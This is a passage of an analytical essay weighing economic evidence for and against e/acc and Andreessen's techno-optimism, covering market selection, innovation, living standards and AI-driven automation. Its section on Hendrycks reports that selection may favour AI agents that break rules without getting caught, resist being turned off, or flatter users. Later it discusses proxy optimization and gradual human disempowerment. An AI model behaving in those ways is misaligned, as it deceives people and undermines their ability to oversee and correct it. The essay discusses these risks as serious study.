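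The survivors of competition need not be very good. Alchian stressed that a firm survives by making some profit, which it can do by being slightly better than its actual rivals, even if all of them perform poorly. Survival can also come from luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that has prospered for a century may therefore only have been lucky, and an observer can't tell without knowing how many companies started.

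Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that because firms that fail to maximize profits tend to disappear, economists can safely assume that the rest do maximize them. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built models to study such claims. The firms in these models follow routines, which work roughly like genes, and reinvest what they earn. When prices are fixed and the same technology is available to every firm, the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate.

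*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews models in which prices change as firms grow, so a method that is profitable while few firms use it may lose money once many do. In some of these models, the market never reaches a stable state, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that when profits are uncertain, firms that maximize expected profits pay out so much to their owners that a run of bad years eventually bankrupts them, while more cautious firms can survive. Investors may not correct these mistakes, because those with wrong expectations can keep a bad firm in business until their own money runs out.

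Andreessen's claim that "the best and most productive ideas win" is stronger than the theory supports, but this doesn't imply that markets usually select bad firms. A restaurant that poisons its customers will probably close, while state-run restaurants have often survived despite serving terrible food. Even where Friedman is right, he is right only about profits, which leaves open whether profitable products are the ones that do people good.

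### Creative destruction can be too slow or too fast

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that economists had been studying the wrong kind of competition. A shop that cuts its prices by 2% threatens nearby shops much less than a new kind of shop that makes them obsolete. He called this replacement of old businesses by new ones "creative destruction", and thought that people paid for innovation because they hoped to gain a temporary monopoly. Andreessen lists him among his "patron saints".

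The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this idea into mathematics in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1990). In their model, firms pay for research in the hope of inventing a better version of a product. The winner has a monopoly until another firm invents a better version still. If a monopoly earns profit π a year, the interest rate is r and the yearly rate at which new inventions arrive is d, then an invention is worth

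V = π/(r + d)

to the firm that makes it. Faster progress elsewhere raises d and makes the prize smaller, because the winner expects to lose it sooner.

Suppose r is 5%, d is 15% and research on a new chip costs $500 million. The new chip would earn $110 million a year and wipe out a rival's chip that earns $100 million. It is worth 110/0.20, or $550 million, to the inventor, so the research goes ahead. But $100 million of the yearly profit is taken from the rival, which economists call the business-stealing effect. The firms' combined profit rises by $10 million a year, and that gain is worth only $200 million at 5% interest, even if every later chip preserves it. The research costs more than it is worth unless buyers and later inventors gain at least another $300 million.

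Now suppose that a chip for a new purpose would earn $60 million a year and displace nobody. It is worth only $300 million to the inventor, who will soon lose the market to an imitator with something better. But later chips would build on the knowledge, so the gain of $60 million a year would be permanent and worth $1.2 billion to society. If the research costs more than $300 million but less than $1.2 billion, no firm will pay for it even though it is worth doing, and the market innovates too little. Under laissez-faire, growth in the model can therefore be slower or faster than would be best, because innovators ignore both the knowledge they leave to others and the losses they cause their rivals.

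The evidence suggests that competitive markets more often innovate too slowly than too fast. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen studied American companies and estimated that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firms that paid for it. This supports e/acc's wish for more innovation but not its dislike of steering, since the usual remedy is a public subsidy for research. The estimate also leaves out harms that don't affect a company's sales or share price, which are the harms that worry critics of fast AI development.

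Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction. In the announcement (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025), the committee's chair, John Hassler, said that growth "cannot be taken for granted" and that people must uphold the mechanisms behind creative destruction.

More competition does not always bring more innovation either. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues, compared British industries between 1973 and 1994, using profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition, forming the inverted U in the title of Chen's *From Creative Destruction to the Inverted-U* (2025). Competition spurs evenly matched firms to innovate so they can escape a price war. But a firm that has fallen behind may not try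 to catch up, because fierce competition would greatly reduce its profits from doing so. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American firms, so the pattern may depend on the country and on how far some firms lag behind others.

### Winning early

Competition can also settle on a technology before anyone knows whether it is the best. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this outcome, which he called lock-in, could happen when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer, and its value rises by 1 with each additional buyer. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with each additional buyer. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone who follows. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 34 from B if the first ten had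 chosen it. Even so, nobody wants to be the first to switch.

His colleague Paul David had given the standard example in 1985. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it, offices bought machines to suit the typists, and the layout remained in use after jamming was no longer a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

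Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed and suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, was involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. They also argued that if a better technology is locked out, someone can make money by getting people to adopt it. The owner of technology B could give it away to the first few users and charge later ones, as software companies often do.

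Liebowitz and Margolis were probably right about keyboards, but their remedy requires an owner with the money to cover the early losses and enough control to recover them later, so it works less well for ideas that nobody owns. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that AI research has repeatedly rewarded ideas that suited the available chips over better ideas. Researchers had the main methods for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks took over the field only in the 2010s, after people found that chips made for video games ran them well. Verdon's unusual chip faces the same obstacle, because almost all AI software is written for conventional chips.

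Governments can cause lock-in too. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, and the economist Robin Cowan traced their early lead to the US Navy, which chose the design for submarines. The risk of lock-in therefore justifies keeping alternatives available, but it doesn't give officials a good reason to choose the winner.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses the evolutionary biology that e/acc relies on to argue against it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he applies biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different ones, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks also cites Fisher's theorem, as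 Beff Jezos and bayeslord do, to argue that a varied population of AIs would adapt faster.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to adapt in a direction that people won't like. For example, one AI agent that runs a company's advertising might be told never to break the law, while another is told not to get caught. The second has every option that the first has and a few more, so on average it will earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent that has become embedded in daily operations will likewise outlast one that its owners can easily turn off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread while harming other people, even if the system has no bad intentions.

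The argument has two premises, that selection rewards selfishness and that selection will override developers' intentions. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject the second in *The Selfish Machine?* They compare developing AI to domesticating animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but people have decided which ones breed for thousands of years, and dogs are friendlier than wolves as a result. Customers have good reasons to want obedient AI, so even a fiercely competitive market might select for it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that went feral, copying themselves without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

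Domestication is the better description of how companies produce AI today, but breeders can select for traits that cause harm. Some have bred flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks points out that developers reward a model for answers that people believe to be true, which can teach it to flatter them. He also notes that once an AI has done well for a year, a company may stop checking its work to save money. Each such step makes the process slightly less like breeding and more like natural selection.

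But Hendrycks defines selfishness too broadly. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, a standard that would also apply to the tractor. The worrying cases are systems that spread because they deceive people or resist correction. How often that happens depends on whether buyers can detect this behaviour and whether the law punishes it. Hendrycks recommends regulation and institutions that reward cooperation, so he doesn't regard the outcome as fixed.

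### When variety is dangerous

Hendrycks agrees with Beff Jezos and bayeslord that variety is valuable, and gives the example of farmers who plant several strains so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. In his example, and in Alchian's example of drivers who run out of petrol, each failure harms only the strain or driver that fails.

Suppose 100 laboratories each try a different design, and each design has a 1% chance of failing badly. If a failure ruins only the laboratory responsible, about one will go bankrupt, and the other 99 can learn from it. If a single failure would ruin everyone, the chance that all 100 designs avoid failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With ten laboratories it would be about 90%. Trying more designs therefore makes disaster more likely when one failure can ruin everyone, even though it speeds up learning when failures are contained.

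Most new technologies belong to the first case, including nearly all chip designs and most uses of AI. An escaped engineered virus belongs to the second, as would an AI system that could copy itself beyond anyone's control. Someone can accept what Fisher proved and still want many experiments of the first kind and very few of the second.

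## Has economic growth tracked human welfare?

Competition can favour whatever grows fastest without favouring what benefits people, so the claim that the techno-capital machine serves people needs separate evidence. Andreessen draws this evidence from the past, writing that "everything good is downstream of growth" and arguing that inventors pass on nearly all the value they create.

### Who gets the value of an invention

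The 2% figure that Andreessen cites comes from a 2004 working paper by William Nordhaus, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits are what firms earn from innovation, beyond a normal return on their capital. Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth across American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the savings from falling costs producers kept.

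Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially captured about 7% of the gains from an innovation, and that their share then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. Suppose an innovation saves $100 million a year forever. Its maker earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $35 million in all. Everyone else gains $93 million in the first year alone. Nordhaus put the innovators' share over the whole life of an innovation, with later years discounted, at 2.2%. His 2005 revision, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

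Andreessen infers that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", but the ratio only describes how producers and their customers divide a gain. It leaves out harm to anyone else, and it doesn't show which customers benefit. A power company could pass on 98% of the savings from a cheaper way of burning coal while its smoke did more damage than the savings were worth. In 2011 Nordhaus himself, with Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn, estimated that air pollution from American coal-fired power stations did damage worth more than the value those stations added to national output. People were still better off with electricity, but the output figures greatly overstated what coal power contributed.

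### Longer lives and higher incomes

The broad record since 1800 strongly supports Andreessen. In 1800, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, and global life expectancy was about 30 years. Today fewer than one in 25 die that young, and life expectancy is over 70. Roughly three-quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth now. Rapid growth in China and India accounts for much of the recent fall.

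Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, tested the connection more precisely. They imagined a person who will be born at random into some country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor or how long she will live. They then asked what fraction of American consumption would leave her equally well off in the United States. Calling that fraction λ, a simplified version of their formula is

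log λ = u·(e − e*)/e* + log(c/c*) + v − v* − ½(σ² − σ*²)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ measures inequality of consumption. The starred letters are the American figures, and u is the value of an average year of life in the other country. The last term is included because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. If two countries differed only in inequality, with σ at 0.7 in one and 0.5 in the other, welfare in the more unequal country would be about 11% lower.

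Across 152 countries, this measure of welfare had a correlation of 0.98 with income per person, but the gap between the two was often large, typically around 35% in the 13 countries with the most detailed data. France had 67% of American income but 92% of American welfare, because the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality. South Africa had 16% of American income but only about 7% of American welfare, largely because AIDS had shortened many lives. Singapore also did much worse on welfare than on income, because its people worked long hours and consumed a small share of what they produced.

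The correlation can be 0.98 despite such gaps because the richest countries have more than fifty times the income of the poorest. Income is therefore a good guide for comparing how well people live in France and Malawi, but a poor one for comparing France and the United States. Jones and Klenow's welfare measure also omits pollution and political freedom. In an appendix, they add that it works poorly for countries in transition, because it treats one year's death rates and working hours as permanent.

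### Does growth make people happier?

The economist Richard Easterlin raised a different doubt in 1974. Richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness in the United States had not risen between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. His explanation was that people judge their income against other people's, so nobody moves up the ranking if everyone's income doubles.

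Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers answered Easterlin in 2008 with surveys from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were clearly more satisfied than people in poor ones, and that the relationship between income and satisfaction was about as strong between countries as within them. The relationship was logarithmic, so doubling an income of $1,000 added about as much satisfaction as doubling one of $50,000. They found no income above which satisfaction stopped rising. They also showed that changes in the survey questions had hidden a rise in satisfaction in Japan, which Easterlin's supporters had often cited.

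Easterlin replied that happiness rises and falls with income during short-term booms and slumps, but that over ten years or more, faster-growing countries show no larger gains in happiness. In China, his best example, life satisfaction fell during the 1990s and had barely recovered by 2010, while consumption per person had roughly quadrupled. The United States is also hard for Stevenson and Wolfers to explain. Income per person nearly doubled there between the early 1970s and 2006, which by their estimates should have raised well-being noticeably, but Americans did not report being any happier.

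Stevenson and Wolfers make the stronger case about rich and poor countries. The effect of growth over time in an already rich country is much less certain, and people may change what they mean by "very happy" as their lives improve. Child mortality does not have that problem, so it is firmer evidence for Andreessen's view than any survey.

### Sixty slow years for British workers

Andreessen also says that technology drives wages up and that "we have 300 years of history that prove it". The first of those centuries contains the best-known counterexample. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker in Britain with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living:

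| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In Allen's account, the new machines raised the demand for capital, and profits rose from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. The owners saved and invested much of this money. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages then rose with productivity. This is a technocapital loop of the kind e/acc's supporters describe. It eventually benefited workers, but many who were adults in 1800 died before then.

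Crafts (2020) disputes these figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He used newer estimates of output and found a much smaller gap, with output per worker rising by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by about 12%. Workers' share of national income hardly changed, because the rise in profits came mostly at the expense of landlords. Britain's population was also growing by more than 1% a year. Crafts estimates that population growth that fast would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so even a small rise was an achievement.

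Part of the disagreement is about which prices to measure wages against. Crafts found that wages kept up with productivity when he used the prices of what Britain produced, such as cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. They lagged when he used the prices of what workers bought. Andreessen is right that falling prices help buyers, but a family that spends most of its wages on bread gains little from cheap cotton.

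Other estimates of real wage growth are higher still. Gregory Clark puts the rise between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5%. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, estimate 35%, using the pay of workers hired by the year to avoid guessing how many days a day-labourer worked. Even Clark's figure is only about 0.6% a year.

National averages also hide the people whom machines replaced. Handloom weavers at first gained from mechanization, because spinning machines made their yarn cheaper. Their pay and working conditions collapsed after factories adopted the power loom, as Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts. The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery was bound to help workers, but later changed his mind. Andreessen relies on Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage but does not mention his later view of machines.

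### Sewers, laws and unions

Public works, as well as economic growth, changed people's lives. In the 1830s and 1840s, life expectancy in Britain's large industrial cities was only about 30 years, roughly ten years below the national average, although wages there were relatively high. Life expectancy there rose substantially in the last decades of the century, as cities built sewers and brought in clean water. Firms had little reason to build sewers for people who could not pay, and one household's sewage endangered its neighbours, so local governments did most of this work.

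The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that higher incomes accounted for between 10% and 25% of the worldwide rise in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. At any given income, people lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s, thanks to vaccination, insect control, antibiotics and better knowledge of hygiene. Estimates of how much particular measures contributed are less certain. David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half the fall in mortality in large American cities in the early 20th century, but a later reanalysis by Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees found much smaller effects.

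Laws also dealt with harms that had no price. Andreessen points out that carbon emissions per American are lower than they were a century ago. But the population has tripled since then, so total emissions, which determine the effect on the climate, have more than doubled. The record on smoke and soot is much better, partly because of the Clean Air Act. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of the law's 1990 amendments, mostly in lives saved, were more than 30 times their costs. The agency was judging a law that it enforces, but even if it overstated the ratio tenfold, the benefits would still exceed the costs.

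The evidence on unions is more mixed. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, argue that wages are unlikely to rise when workers can't push for their share of productivity growth. They also think that for wages to rise, automation must come with new tasks for workers or more hiring in related industries. Yet British wages were growing well before Parliament gave unions secure legal status in 1871, and Allen's model reproduces that growth without including unions. Unions and factory laws probably improved hours and safety more than average pay in this period.

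Defenders of growth can accept most of this. Andreessen says markets create the wealth that pays for welfare programmes and basic research, and poor cities could not have afforded modern waterworks. Medicines are also technology. Scientists at Oxford developed penicillin as a drug, and American companies worked out how to mass-produce it with government help.

The commentator James Pethokoukis defends the manifesto in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023), arguing that journalists mistook textbook economics for libertarian ideology. Technological progress raises productivity, which raises incomes in the long run, as the left-leaning economist Paul Krugman would agree. Pethokoukis also allows government a big role in funding early research. His argument is a good answer to critics who deny that growth made people richer, but a weaker defence of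 Andreessen's claim about "everything good", because it concerns income. The growth record also includes public waterworks and pollution laws, so it cannot show what markets would have achieved without them.

### When a measure leaves something out

Output and profit are measurable proxies for what people care about. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. For example, if a central bank restrains one kind of lending because it has tended to accompany inflation, banks find other ways to lend. The usual, simpler statement of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

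*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a version of this for a machine that optimizes a proxy. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the machine's goal covers only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can increase one only by reducing another.

In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, some make goods for sale and the rest keep the river clean. Welfare is the number of workers making goods multiplied by the number keeping the river clean, so people need some of both. Because nobody pays for a clean river, competition keeps drawing workers into making goods.

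| Making goods | Cleaning the river | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

Output rises at every step. Welfare rises with it until half the workers make goods, then falls, and by the end the town is much worse off than when it started. An economist with data from only the first three rows would correctly find that output tracked welfare perfectly, but could not predict the later fall in welfare from that correlation.

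The theorem requires two conditions. First, for any level of welfare u, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as u must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this, if each further unit of resources spent on a feature adds less welfare than the last. Second, at least one feature missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. If both conditions hold, a machine that keeps optimizing the same proxy will eventually push welfare below any given level. This is true of any proxy that omits at least one feature.

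One objection is that the model fixes limits that economic growth loosens. Suppose new machines double what every worker in the town can do, at either task. Each welfare figure in the table then quadruples. With 90 workers making goods, welfare is 3,600 instead of 900, and the town stays better off than at the start as long as at least three people look after the river. With only one, welfare is 396, below the original 900. Technology gives people more room for error, which may be why growth has done so much good despite its unpriced harms, but it does not help if competition uses up the unmeasured good faster than productivity improves.

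A market is also less rigid than the machine in the theorem. If fishermen owned the river, they could charge firms for polluting it, and the harm would begin to affect profits. Voters can also change the rules. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies can each make optimization safe in their model. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its goal omits, roughly as a strict pollution limit does. The other is to keep revising the goal as conditions change, which works only if the machine wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to react.

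Britain's first steam-powered cotton mill opened in 1785, but Parliament did not limit women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours' work a day until 1847. If a technology spread several times as fast and legislators responded as slowly, it could do most of its harm before they regulated it.

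## Would growth still serve people if machines could replace their labour?

Almost all the growth since 1800 took place in economies that needed workers, so we can't tell from it what happens when machines can do the work instead. Andreessen thinks people will always have well-paid work, for two reasons. The first is David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which he says "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology" in a free market. The second is that employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more hour of work adds. He argues that technology raises pay by making workers more productive, and he expects AI to keep doing this "with no upper bound".

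Comparative advantage depends on what people give up when they choose one task over another. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time she could spend operating. Ricardo showed that countries gain from trade in the same way, even if one of them is better at making everything.

### How a machine can cap a wage

Suppose a machine rents for $1 an hour and writes 10 reports in that time, so a report costs 10 cents. A person who writes one report an hour can earn at most 10 cents an hour, because any employer who had to pay her more would rent the machine.

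She may earn more at something else, such as gardening. If the machine can tidy two gardens an hour and she can tidy one, a garden costs 50 cents by machine, and she can charge up to that much. Gardening is her comparative advantage because the machine is only twice as good as she is at it, but ten times as good at reports. Trade still helps her, since one garden pays for five reports that would have taken her five hours to write. But eight hours of gardening earn her at most $4, and if food and rent cost $10 a day, she can't live on it. Ricardo's theory implies that she will have something to sell, but it doesn't set a minimum price, and if the pay is too low to live on, she may not have a job in any useful sense.

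The productivity argument has a similar gap. A mechanical digger raises its driver's pay because someone has to drive it, but the gardening machine works without the gardener. If next year's model tidies four gardens an hour for the same rent, her maximum wage falls to 25 cents, even though she works as well as before.

Her pay might not fall if machines were scarce. If other firms would pay $100 an hour for the machine, using it on a garden would cost $50, and she could charge almost as much. Some customers might also pay extra for a human gardener. Or, if she owned a machine, she could rent it out day and night at $1 an hour and make $24 a day, six times what she earns from gardening.

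### Models of full automation

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024) study the same problem for whole economies in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, work is divided into small tasks, which machines learn in order of difficulty. Automation lowers wages by leaving fewer tasks that only people can do, but investment in machines raises them, because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

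In the simplest version of the model, one unit of capital does as much work as one worker. With K units of capital and L workers, people earn more than machines as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below K/(K + L). With three units of capital per worker, that threshold is 75%. Above that, there are too few tasks that only people can do to employ everyone. The remaining workers compete with machines, and everybody's wage falls to the rent on a machine. If investment raises capital to nine units per worker, the threshold rises to 90%. If automation moves faster than investment, wages can therefore collapse well before machines can do every task.

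Korinek and Suh simulated several futures. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast but wages collapse. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves many tasks that are hard to automate. Wages fall, then recover once investment catches up. Slower automation could help workers, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output.

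Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages but not about workers' share of income. He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, which is limited at any given time. A person's work is then worth the computing power it saves, as the gardener's hour was worth half an hour of machine time. In the simplest case, total output is

Y = A·(Q + H)

Here Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers receive A·H, so their share of output is H/(Q + H). If Q and H are both 10, workers get half of all output. If Q then grows to 990, they get 1%, although their wages haven't changed.

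Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage does not prevent this. In Ricardo's textbook case, two countries trade and at least one makes only a single product. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both products and sets their relative price. An economy full of AI systems would be like that large country, with human workers as its small trading partner.

Restrepo still expects workers as a group to earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way. This argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, but thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Individual workers could still earn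 less, and he expects sudden losses for some if AI learns their jobs when computing power is already plentiful.

The two models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the simplest version of Korinek and Suh's, the wage after full automation equals what a worker would produce without machines. Restrepo's baseline is also an economy that has only human skill. Wages could stay above that level and still fall disastrously for people who now earn their living with the help of tractors, power stations and computers.

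### Would people still pay for human work?

Customers may still want a person to do a job that a machine could do. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, builds an optimistic case on this preference. Around 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap in the same way. People would then spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, care and hospitality.

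Imas offers some evidence that people value human work for its own sake. Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Knowing that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. However, Imas acknowledges that labour's share of income may shrink, and he worries about poorer countries that rely on selling standardized goods to richer ones.

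The economist Philip Trammell works through a similar argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people get satisfaction of

10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

from K machine-made goods and L live human performances. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra good adds less than the one before. With one performance per person and one machine-made good, performances take 9% of spending. With five machine-made goods they take 52%, and with ten they take 99%. A mild taste for human performers could therefore make them the main earners in a very rich economy.

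Trammell doubts this will happen, because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would end up with nearly all the income, since nobody can use endless horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Watching a human performance also takes time, which people might rather spend on far better machine-made entertainment. He concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income without reversing it, though he thinks wages may rise.

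Trammell and Imas could both be right, since many people could work as teachers and carers while most income went to the owners of machines. But the teachers and carers would need customers with money. If nearly all new income went to a few owners, the number of good jobs would depend on how many human services those owners wanted to buy.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

American workers' share of income is already falling. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

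The decline in this figure is weak evidence of AI's effect, because it began long before AI could do much office work. A different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, covers businesses and includes an estimate for the self-employed. S&P Global (2026) reports that it averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) attributes the long decline to technological and structural causes, which AI looks likely to strengthen.

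A smaller share for workers doesn't always mean more for shareholders. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, points out that some of the increase in other income went to the government. Pay can also rise while workers' share of national income falls. If national income rises by 5% and pay by 4%, a share of 50% drops to about 49.5%. To show that AI was responsible for a fall, economists would need evidence such as a steeper drop in workers' share in the industries that used AI most.

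### Gradual disempowerment

People would worry less about receiving a small share of income if they could still vote themselves a larger one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people might lose that power too, even without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotting companies, and partly because these systems need people to run. Nobody has yet seen how these systems would treat people if they could run without them.

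People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and they earn wages because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output. If AI did the work, most of the money would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Firms would also hand more decisions to AI, because a company that waited for human approval would lose business to faster rivals.

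States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and obedience. Governments built schools when they needed skilled workers and extended political rights when they needed willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for policing would need its citizens' consent less, and they would find it harder to revolt.

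Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data for later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it showed that a cultural pattern can survive because machines reproduce it easily.

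Using one of these systems to correct another can backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the problem of lost wages, but it would also gain power over people who now depended on it, just when it had stopped depending on them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that restrained them.

Andreessen has a similar fear of dependence. He says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", while Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run by AI to cattle on an industrial farm. Andreessen thinks people should have productive work instead, but they might no longer be able to find it if machines could replace their labour.

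Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Nick Land expects a similar loss of human control, though he doesn't regret it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not estimate how likely either outcome is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, since companies would lose customers and angry voters would demand limits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states compete with each other, so a government that limited AI might fear falling behind.

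### The intelligence curse

States that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil money gains little by educating its citizens. Some writers on AI predict a similar "intelligence curse", in which companies and governments that earn their money from AI get no return from investing in people. Unlike oil, which runs out and needs some workers to extract it, AI could keep improving and eventually run itself.

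But oil states differ greatly. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, early deaths among children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Rulers would have less reason to share if AI made revolts easy to prevent.

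Norway is a more encouraging case. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its state fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Voters can evidently make a government share wealth that few of them helped to produce. Pensioners in many countries do the same. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its police, courts and ministries, and a government with capable enough AI might not need people for those jobs.

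### Property, AI assistants and falling prices

Many people who don't work already live on income from property, and the law protects them. If everyone owned a share of the machines, falling wages would matter much less. But ownership is very unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that once machines replace labour, income will follow ownership, and inequality will keep growing unless governments redistribute wealth. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that such predictions mix many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* doubts that today's property rights would remain stable in such a world.

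Less secure property rights could help people without property or hurt those who have only a little. Voters might take wealth from a few owners, but the owners of the most powerful AI might also ignore small shareholders' claims. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. A legislature would have to arrange that, so the techno-capital machine would need some political direction to serve everyone in this way.

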